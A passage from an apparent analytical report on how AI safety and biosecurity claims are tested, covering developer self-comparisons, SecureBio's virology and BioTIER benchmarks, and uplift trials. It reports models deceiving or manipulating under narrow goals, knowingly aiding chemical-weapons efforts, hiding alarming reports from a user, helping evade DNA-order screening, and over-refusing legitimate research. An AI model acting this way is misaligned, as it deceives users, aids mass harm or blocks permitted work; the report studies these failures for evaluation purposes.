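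Gray Swan's test compared Opus 4.5 with rival models, using a fixed collection of attacks that had already worked on several models. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed collections can give false confidence, because a model that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones. It therefore also ran a harder test, with attackers that adapt to the model they face, but there it compared Opus 4.5 only with other Claude models. In coding tasks with extended reasoning on, Opus 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4.5. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 17.7% to 0.3% with one attempt, and from 70.0% to 10.0% with 200.

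### When the developer's finding goes against its own model

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In the launch post, Anthropic called it "just as well-aligned as its predecessor" overall, and charted its misalignment score beside those of other Claude models but not those of other developers' models. That month, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage human work.

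Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quotes two findings from that report. In some test environments, when testers told Opus 4.6 to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, it seemed "more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants" than earlier models from Anthropic and from other developers. In new tests, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were unusually open to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. They had knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts towards chemical weapons.

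The first finding is a comparison with rivals that the developer loses. The sentence Axios quotes is about as bare as Amodei's remark on DeepSeek: it names no rival and gives no rates. Like DeepSeek's unfavourable results for R1, though, it is more believable than a boast. (Anthropic may have gained some reputation for candour.)

It doesn't contradict the launch post, because an overall score averages many scenarios and a fault that appears in only a few of them barely changes the score. If narrow-goal scenarios make up 2% of an audit and the rate of deception in them rises from 10% to 60%, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. A business that plans to give a model one goal and let it negotiate with other people would care far more about the 60% rate than the overall rate.

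The second finding casts doubt on the claim of November 2025, because it concerns the model that Anthropic had called the best-aligned in the industry. There was a hint of the problem in the earlier card, which reported that Opus 4.5 had refused 88% of 112 malicious computer tasks, all but 13. The newer tests covered that kind of work more thoroughly and revealed more problems. The old ranking could still be correct, since rival models might have done worse on the newer tests, but it was based on tests that had missed a fault in the top-ranked model.

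By July 2026, Anthropic was also assessing risk by comparison with one of its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the company's judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. A developer can support this kind of claim more easily because it has full access to both models. But a buyer can't use it to judge a competitor's model, and if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may repeat the mistake with Opus 5.

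### How a developer's position can bias a comparison

When a developer chooses which faults to look for, it naturally picks those it already knows about, which at first counts against its own model. Almost all of OpenAI's 13 scenarios began as attempts to make its own smaller reasoning models misbehave. Its testers had also found many of the conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on those instructions. Anthropic built its test of blackmail by AI agents around Claude's known problems.

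A developer's test can start to favor its own model once the developer trains its next model to avoid the faults the test covers. Suppose there are twenty kinds of fault, and two companies' models each show every kind 5% of the time. The first company tests for ten of them and trains its model until the rate for those ten falls to 1%. The second does the same with the other ten. Both models now average 3% across all twenty kinds, but on each company's test, its own model fails 1% of the time and the rival's fails 5%. Each company can truthfully announce that, on its own test, the other's model fails five times as often.

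This doesn't require training on the test questions themselves, though that can happen too. Anthropic first stated in the Opus 4.5 card that it had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. It later corrected the card because its training mixture had included the public test questions, and it replaced the published score with one from questions it hadn't used. ARC-AGI-1 tests capability, but a developer could as easily train on safety test questions by mistake.

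Training against a known fault can also create another that the test for the first doesn't measure. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 to ignore suspicious instructions in search results and files. An early version then ignored a set of alarming, invented news reports about Anthropic and gave the user a cheerful summary as though it had never seen them. A prompt injection score would reflect the benefit of that training but not this fault, which Anthropic thinks the training probably caused.

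A developer's own model may also favour its own style when grading, as GPT-4o may have done in DeepSeek's assessment. Hiding the models' names, as Anthropic did in the exchange, helps only if the grader can't recognise the style. Using graders from three companies is better. If each marks its own family's misbehaviour 0.3 points too leniently, averaging gives all three families the same 0.1-point benefit, so they stay in the right order. But a company with no grader on the panel gets no such benefit. Anthropic's chart for Opus 4.5 shows only the average of the three graders, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with Claude about which model was best.

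A developer can usually test its rivals' models only through public access, but it can test its own without filters, study their internals and fix a faulty set-up. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI gave up one advantage in the main comparison. Its models accept an extra layer of instructions from software developers, which raised o3's tutoring score above 98%. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left that layer out.

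### What publishing the test code corrects

Anthropic has released Petri as open-source software, so anyone can use it to audit a model. This answers several of the objections above. Outsiders can read the scenarios and the grader's instructions, replace Claude with another grader, turn on reasoning for a rival's model, or add a model that Anthropic left out. A company that thinks its model got an unfair score can rerun the test and publish the transcripts.

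They still couldn't have reproduced the Opus 4.5 comparison exactly at the time, because Anthropic had used an unfinished version of Petri and a preview of the model. Even with the same code, two runs produce different conversations because the AI tester improvises, and a hosted model can change between runs.

Even with open code, the tests cover only the faults Anthropic chose until someone writes other scenarios. Once the scenarios are public, any developer can train its model to do well on them, and later scores will then partly measure which developers did so. Keeping new scenarios private avoids this, but readers must again trust the tester, whether that is the developer or an independent assessor such as SecureBio.

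An outside reviewer can check the reasoning as well as the scores. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A similar review of the "best-aligned" claim could have included the rivals' transcripts and each grader's separate scores.

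## SecureBio's virology test and its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

An outside assessor needs good tests and access to the models to check a developer's claims about biology. SecureBio has its own tests, and OpenAI has repeatedly let it try models before release. SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it published with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in 2025. According to Hindustan Times, results like those from VCT have influenced AI companies' decisions to add safeguards.

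### How the test works

VCT has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio lists topics such as isolating viruses, growing tissue, altering genes and working out why an experiment failed. Some questions include images, and many depend on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by working in a laboratory and rarely write down. The methods are *dual-use*, meaning they serve both ordinary research and misuse, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of the model Beam.

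In an invented example of the format, a student adds a harmless virus to a dish of cells, where it should leave clear spots, but no spots appear. The question then lists several statements about possible causes, such as old cells, a faulty incubator or the wrong stain, and more than one may be correct. To get the mark, a candidate has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

This strict scoring lowers scores and widens the gaps between candidates. Suppose every question had five statements and a candidate judged each one independently. Guessing would get about 3% of questions right, or 1 in 32. A candidate who judged 74% of statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions right, while one who judged 91% correctly would get about 62%. An advantage of 17 percentage points on single statements would therefore nearly triple the score.

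About three dozen virologists took parts of the test in their own specialties, with access to the internet. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. When compared with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 outscored all of them. Comparisons with experts can no longer distinguish the leading models, because a model can't rank above the 100th percentile.

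Specialists average only 22%, so some official answers may be wrong or reflect the habits of one laboratory. Even so, matching the official answers 61% of the time requires a good deal of virology knowledge, unless the model has had access to the answers or can guess them from the wording. SecureBio partly guards against both possibilities by keeping a private set of questions for each of its tests and comparing models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It has also written an updated version, VCT-v2, that makes such shortcuts harder, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions.

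### Comparing VCT scores

The scores of OpenAI's models on SecureBio's virology test rose from 52.0% for GPT-5.5 to about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. In between, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, run without Codex, OpenAI's software for giving a model tools. SecureBio's chart shows GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together at the top. By this measure of capability, neither of these two models is clearly safer than the other.

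SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. A margin this narrow can only describe how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all those that virologists could have written, the 95% margin is up to 5.5 points either way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about ten questions, and another set of questions might have reversed their order.

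Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because they can reflect differences in test conditions as well as in the models. Beam's developer used only the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. It says it excluded 172 of 279 questions, leaving 107, but SecureBio's total is 322, so the two may have used different versions. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, which it didn't name, but in April SecureBio had found that GPT-5.5 scored highest among leading models, at 52.0%.

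How a tester counts refusals can change a score even more. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. It scores 36% if refusals count as wrong, 60% if the tester leaves them out, and 76% if they count as right, as they do in one of OpenAI's own calculations. SecureBio leaves them out and calls the result "refusal-corrected".

Correcting a score for refusals works well if a model refuses few questions. On SecureBio's companion test about high-concern human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 got a higher corrected score, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and those it answered may have been the easier ones. SecureBio puts a warning sign beside such scores in its charts.

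### What a high score leaves untested

Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. His review of the gap between benchmarks and real-world risk draws on hundreds of papers about benchmarks, trials with people, DNA screening, developers' policies and attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. He published it as a preprint in late August 2026, before peer review.

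A high VCT score is good evidence that a model can diagnose many laboratory problems when an expert describes them. In a real laboratory, someone has to notice the problem and know which details matter, but VCT questions already describe the problem, include the relevant details and list possible explanations. The test also doesn't measure whether a user could carry out the model's advice by hand.

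The user would also need to recognise bad advice. A model that scores 61% gets 39% of the questions at least partly wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when it is misleading them. This happened to novices in the Active Site trial, where the models often gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

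Laboratory troubleshooting is also only one part of an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls the available tests "snapshots" of where a model could help.

The effect of better troubleshooting depends on who is using the model. In a simplified example, an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and a model raises the chance of success at one of them from 10% to 60%. A novice with a 10% chance at each of the other four steps goes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing the attack to 6 in 100,000. A skilled group with a 90% chance at each of the other four goes from about 7% to 39%. The same help adds thousands of times more to the skilled group's chance of success than to the novice's. A VCT score doesn't measure which kind of user will attempt an attack, or how many will.

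The VCT also does not show whether a model can think of an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra had one of the highest VCT scores on record, but OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards and see whether open-ended prompts would produce ideas for biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

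Building parts of a weapon to fill these gaps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A team at Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025. It designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences on a computer to see whether they would get past suppliers' checks, but it didn't make any of them to test whether they worked. According to Hindustan Times, the researchers had heard that making them might look like weapons development.

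VCT may also understate the danger, because it measures answers to set questions, while a current model can also write code, run biological software and work through a long task. SecureBio's experts thought that GPT-5.5's tendency to withhold practical detail probably limited how much it helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people by pointing them towards the right research problems and tools. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although its limited judgement meant it still needed human input.

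### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

The post about VCT's first results notes that public models had overtaken experts many months before the test could confirm it. The post therefore argues for testing models before release, when the developer can still change them.

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It published its summary on December 2.

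OpenAI supplied three versions of the model: one with its biological classifiers off, one with full production safeguards, and a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found strong capabilities but no sudden jump. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on VCT and on the test about human pathogens, and worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge.

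SecureBio also set tasks in which the model worked as an agent, using software over many steps. In one, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The railfree variant's results ranged from 77.9% to 106.6% across the tasks. A result above 100% means its version beat the published one.

Another task tested whether the model could get an order past DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check the requested sequences to avoid supplying material for a dangerous organism. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant. A high score doesn't mean that the method would be practical for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, set a record on SecureBio's screening task with a known method that would be inconvenient to use.

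The variants differed far more in how often they refused the screening task:

| GPT-6.2 Astra variant | Refusal training | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | Off | 0% |
| First variant without classifiers | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant without classifiers | On | Off | 100% |
| Three production variants | On | On | 100% |

The 2.1% was surprising because earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this task even with their classifiers off. In some cases, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped evade the screening. SecureBio considered this less risky than using the original sequence, but warned that the user could apply the same approach to a dangerous sequence.

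Customers with the ordinary protections would not have got this help, because the classifiers blocked every request. But an attacker may find a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. Suppose a disguised request gets past the classifiers 5% of the time, and the disguise doesn't affect the model's own refusals. The first variant would then answer about 4.9% of disguised requests, and the updated one would answer none.

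The updated variant's perfect score is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the fault on this task, but weaker evidence that it did so for other dangerous requests, because OpenAI knew which behaviour had worried SecureBio when it prepared the new version. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests and gives them only summary scores, but a developer can still train a model to refuse requests about evading DNA screening without seeing the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that the company adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after its resistance to jailbreaks got worse. The quoted passage doesn't mention SecureBio's finding.

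### The variant and the date

With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra would have ranked far below GPT-6 Astra on this task on October 30, but level with it after SecureBio tested the updated variant. The two models would have tied both times with the classifiers on. Any ranking on this task therefore needs to include the variant and the date.

SecureBio accounted for such differences in its report on GPT-5.5. That model refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, but SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with classifiers on and GPT-5.5 with them off. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about which model would refuse more accurately in public use.

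A ranking also needs a definition of refusal. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of requests on an earlier screening task, but typically submitted a partly correct answer even when it refused. In one protein-design task, it included a refusal in every run and still earned points, often by describing a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original requirements.

These refusal rates also don't measure over-refusal, which Turner encountered when he tried to have Claude agents check the facts in his review against his sources. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused because the review discusses safeguards and how people evade them, so he checked the facts himself.

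### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

Since outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, they have to decide whether to trust the assessor. AEF-1 is a standard for this kind of work from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group to which SecureBio belongs. SecureBio helped to write the standard, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against it. In its published principles, SecureBio groups its commitments under AEF-1 into five areas:

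- **Access.** SecureBio requests versions close to the one the public will get, and versions without safeguards. It discloses what it received and says if that wasn't enough.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for others. It discloses which applies, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports. Developers may suggest ways to bring out a model's full capability, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra.
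- **Methods and results.** It publishes the tests it ran, the settings, the scores, the model configurations and the dates of access, except where that would reveal sensitive information.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

Amodei's remark about DeepSeek would not have met most of these requirements. But an assessor could meet all five and still get a wrong result by using a weak test. SecureBio is also judging its own compliance with a standard it helped to write.

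SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to help it find leaked questions, and it doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests. If it finds an error in a report, it publishes a correction.

### Whether SecureBio can publish an unwelcome ranking

A developer can refuse to let SecureBio test its next model. An assessor that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to soften bad news, even if nobody asks it to.

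SecureBio says developers have no influence over its findings. They see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but can't remove a poor result. Where it considers disclosure appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present the findings out of context.

Its record supports this answer so far. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio reported that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts on BioTIER, while the best models refused over 90%. Despite this unfavorable comparison, OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio then also published the 2.1% figure.

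But OpenAI had fixed the fault behind that figure before the public release, and SecureBio published its summary two weeks after the release. A harder test of SecureBio's independence would be deciding whether to disclose, on launch day, a serious fault that the developer had refused to fix. SecureBio's rules allow it to do so, but the developer could then choose not to invite it back.

SecureBio doesn't seem to have published a comparable pre-release report on a model from Anthropic, Google or xAI. It does work with Anthropic. *SecureBio*, a page in an unofficial digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists VCT and a DNA-screening task among the tests SecureBio helped develop for that assessment. Supplying a test gives an assessor less control than running it and publishing the results.

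The lack of comparable reports on rivals' models makes OpenAI look worse in one respect. OpenAI supplied an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers, and SecureBio reported that it rarely refused the screening task. A rival's model might have had the same fault without anyone outside the company knowing. Readers who treat the finding as evidence that OpenAI is less careful than its rivals penalise OpenAI for allowing an outside test.

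SecureBio doesn't need early access to test models that anyone can use, so a developer can't prevent an unfavourable score by withholding it. The public dashboard covers models from nine companies, and SecureBio says it runs them all through the same system with identical configurations. These tests can compare how public versions answer or refuse, but they can't show what a closed model would do without its safeguards.

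Other assessors also have ties to developers. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that xAI's Grok 4.6 was better than the other models tested at telling routine viral engineering work from dangerous requests. xAI names LatchBio among the outside evaluators whose work complements its own tests. A reader would want to know who paid for the comparison and whether LatchBio had the same access to each model, though the relationship doesn't make the result wrong.

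Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, because charitable money is unpredictable and too scarce. An assessor would then depend less on any one company's money, but each company could still decide which assessors to give access. SecureBio would need a railfree variant of each closed model to compare rivals with their safeguards removed, and any company that expected to do badly could refuse to provide one.

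## BioTIER: refusal of dangerous biology questions across developers

In July 2026, SecureBio published BioTIER, a benchmark that compares how different developers' public models respond to dangerous biology questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 52 models from ten American, European and Chinese developers.

### Three tiers and two scores

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds. The prompts fall into three tiers:

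- *Catastrophe Avoidance* (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as evading the checks on DNA orders. SecureBio thinks models should refuse these prompts for everyone, apart from a few vetted researchers who test the safeguards.
- *Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern* (149 prompts) covers topics such as general methods of engineering viruses. SecureBio thinks models should answer verified researchers but not the public.
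- *Related Biology* (144 prompts) covers harmless questions that models should always answer. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. Ten of this tier's 24 themes are close to the boundary with dangerous material, such as the history of bioweapons programmes.

A model's *refuse score* is the share of the 398 prompts in the two hazardous tiers that it refuses. Its *permit score* is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers.

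### Running and grading the test

SecureBio tested the models between April and June 2026. It used publicly available versions, so the results for a closed model include the effect of any classifiers the developer runs alongside it. SecureBio sent each prompt ten times, with no tools or follow-up messages, and averaged the results.

SecureBio counted a refusal if the developer's service reported blocking the request. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read the answer and voted on whether it contained the specific substance that the prompt asked for. A partial answer counted as an answer, even with warnings, but general background without the requested detail counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of answers. An empty reply also counted as a refusal, so a model could get credit for a technical fault.

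The choice of graders can matter a lot. Reflection, the developer of Beam, ran the same 542 prompts with three other models as graders and three runs per prompt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists a refuse score of 61.3% for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 47.1% in SecureBio's test. One of Reflection's three graders was gpt-oss-120b itself. Other settings may also have contributed to the 14-point difference, but either way a reader can't add Reflection's scores to SecureBio's ranking.

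### The ranking

| Model | Tested (2026) | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 22 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | May 12 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 11 | 67.2% | about 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | June 9 | 47.1% | about 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 11 | 45.5% | about 98% or more |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 24 | 33.4% | about 98% or more |
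| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | May 12 | 5.6% | about 98% or more |

Anthropic's larger models had the highest refuse scores, but the company's name alone is a poor guide to how often a model refuses. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the hazardous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 refused more than the other Chinese models, as it had on CAISI's private biology test.

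The order of the top models means little. Sonnet 4.6 leads Opus 4.8 by 1.5 points, but its 95% margin of error, allowing for the choice of prompts, is about two points either way. The margin for GPT-5.5 is nearly five points.

Models with the same refuse score can also have very different policies. A model that refused every prompt in the most dangerous tier and answered every dual-use prompt would score 249/398, or about 63%. A model that refused 63% of each tier would get the same score, although SecureBio would consider it much more dangerous. Beam, which scored 64.6% in Reflection's test, refused a slightly higher share of the dual-use prompts (67.3%) than of the most dangerous ones (62.9%).

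### Why both scores are needed

A program that refused everything would have a perfect refuse score and a permit score of zero. One that refused 40% of all prompts at random would score 40% and 60%. Neither can tell a dangerous question from a harmless one, and in both cases the two scores add up to 100%. A simple measure of how well a model distinguishes the two is therefore

J = refuse score + permit score − 100%,

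which statisticians call Youden's J. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest refuse score of all 52 models, but its J is 73%, while Opus 4.8's is at least 81%.

J treats a point on one score as worth a point on the other, which may not suit a particular decision. In early November 2026, SecureBio's refuse and permit scores were about 99% and 56.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and about 80% and 98% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Grok has the better J, at 78% against 56%. Now suppose that users ask a million biology questions, that one in a thousand is hazardous, and that the models behave as they did in the test:

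| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions answered (of 1,000) | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless questions refused (of 999,000) | about 433,000 | about 20,000 |

Claude gives 190 fewer hazardous answers and refuses about 413,000 more harmless questions, or roughly 2,200 for each hazardous answer avoided. Claude is the better choice if a hazardous answer does, on average, more than 2,200 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is quite possible in biology, where a refusal usually delays someone by a few minutes and the worst misuse could cause a pandemic. But most people who ask a hazardous question probably don't intend an attack, and many of the answers may be useless to those who do.

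The calculation probably overstates the downside of Claude's caution, because BioTIER has an unusually large share of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes over-refusals as mostly errors of judgement on borderline questions. The results for Sonnet 4.6 mostly fit this description. It usually refused 23 of the 60 harmless borderline prompts and 10 of the other 84 harmless prompts. But those ten included three of the six questions on protein engineering, which is ordinary science.

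### Changes after release

On July 2, SecureBio repeated the test on four leading models with the same prompts and graders. In the autumn it began running BioTIER regularly, and on November 12 it published the first month of results, for models from ten developers. Most lines on its charts were flat, but two models changed noticeably. The table gives the four repeated tests and the two autumn changes.

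| Model | Score | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Refuse | 94.9% (May 28) | 95.0% (July 2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refuse | 45.5% (May 11) | 73.5% (July 2) |
| GPT-5.5 | Refuse | 67.2% (May 11) | 52.3% (July 2) |
| Grok 4.20 | Refuse | 80.2% (May 12) | 68.0% (July 2) |
| Grok 4.7 | Refuse | 88.5% (early October) | about 80% (early November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permit | 37.3% (October 29) | 56.7% (November 5) |

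Gemini's refuse score rose by 28 points while its permit score barely changed, so a developer can make a model refuse many more hazardous questions without making it noticeably less useful for harmless ones. Opus 5.5 improved by answering about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts than it had a week earlier, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones.

SecureBio could identify part of the cause because it records whether each refusal was generated by the model or was a block by the service. In May, the model generated all of Gemini's refusals, but by July nearly all of them were blocks by the service. SecureBio also attributes the autumn changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to such blocks. The developers therefore appear to have changed the system-level safeguards rather than the models.

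Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it didn't want to delay the release while it refined its classifier. Over the following weeks, it consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. The new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. That weaker model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. A customer who asked "Fable 5" the same question at launch and again in August could have received answers from two or three different models. A developer could also revise a model's standing instructions or retrain the model without renaming it.

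A ranking of hosted models is therefore only reliable for the dates of the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from last of the four retested models to second in just over seven weeks, and Opus 5.5's permit score rose by 19 points in one week. Other models stayed the same for a month, and the old scores can't be used to predict which will change. SecureBio's original ranking also combines results from different months, since it tested GPT-5.4 on April 8 and GLM-5.2 on June 24.

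Very large gaps are safer to rely on. Nothing SecureBio has seen would close the 89-point gap between Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Results for a downloaded open-weight model also stay valid longer, because only the user can alter that copy.

### What the scores leave out

BioTIER measures how a model responds to a single, undisguised question in English. SecureBio didn't try jailbreaks or long conversations, so a model with a refuse score of 95% might still answer dangerous questions from a determined attacker.

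The graders also didn't check whether an answer was correct or useful. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, but many of its answers may have been wrong. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper limit on the information a user could get. This limit holds for someone who asks once and accepts the reply, but an attacker with a good jailbreak could get more.

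A high score for one model also does little to protect the public if people can switch to another. SecureBio found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and five other permissive models together answered 388 of the hazardous prompts, only nine more than DeepSeek-V3.1 answered alone. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in capability.

The tiers depend on experts' judgement of what models should refuse, and other experts might draw the lines elsewhere. One theme in the most dangerous tier has 12 prompts, and 36 of the 52 models usually answered all of them. Even Sonnet 4.6 answered half. SecureBio calls this a blind spot and may be right, but developers may instead have considered the topic and decided it was safe to discuss. Outsiders can't judge because SecureBio withholds the theme's name.

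The harmless prompts are also generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a model that simply refused long, practical questions could do fairly well on both scores. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set frame the task in the same way and differ only in biological risk.

Results from *RefusalBench* and BioTIER suggest that a model's reputation for caution can depend on the test. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. On BioTIER, Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of hazardous prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones. It therefore looks far too strict on *RefusalBench* and far too lax on BioTIER. The tests use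 different prompts and may use different settings, so it isn't clear which result better predicts what a biologist would experience.

Developers can get some of the prompts to test models before release. SecureBio keeps the others private, as it does with its other tests, to help it detect whether developers have trained on the shared ones. Several AI companies helped pay to develop the benchmark, though Marshall and colleagues write that funders had no say in its content or analysis.

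### The complaint from biologists

Many biologists think the leading models already refuse too much. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that models trained to refuse by default disrupt legitimate work and lose researchers' trust. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who said of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle also helped write LatchBio's benchmark, which Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* as a test of both caution and usefulness. It gives AI agents 61 routine research tasks to complete and 46 that conceal a hazard they have to notice.

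Needless refusals can also do more harm than wasting a few minutes. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. If refusals hinder emergency work even occasionally, their average harm could be much higher than most users' experience suggests.

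Anthropic largely concedes the point. It says it expected Fable 5's launch restrictions to frustrate legitimate users, and it admitted in August that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It defends the restrictions by arguing that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that misuse could be catastrophic.

Verified access could ease the conflict, since the same question may be reasonable from a virologist and worrying from a stranger. Anthropic now offers life science professionals versions of its models with more permissive safeguards, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a separate programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users for access to advanced capabilities. Marshall and colleagues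 support such access for the dual-use tier, but warn that people may share or fake credentials, and that a developer can verify identity more easily than intent.

BioTIER's published scores don't reflect special access for verified experts, because SecureBio tests what the general public gets. A developer that refuses dual-use questions from everyone would get the same refuse score as one that answers them only for verified virologists.

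## Experiments on whether AI helps people do biology

BioTIER and similar benchmarks measure how often a model answers dangerous questions, but not whether the answers would help anyone in a laboratory. Researchers test that with an *uplift trial*, in which they give some people AI models and others only the internet, set both groups the same tasks, and compare how well they do.

### How an uplift trial works

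Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. If people chose their own group, the most motivated or technically minded might choose AI, and they might have done better even without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, although small groups can still differ by chance.

The task has to be a safe stand-in for the dangerous one, such as making a harmless virus by similar methods.

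Scorers shouldn't know which group the work came from, since one who expects AI to help might be generous with a borderline result. Researchers can't hide the assignment from participants, who know whether they have a chatbot. Good trials also register their main outcome in advance, so researchers can't later pick whichever result looks most striking.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

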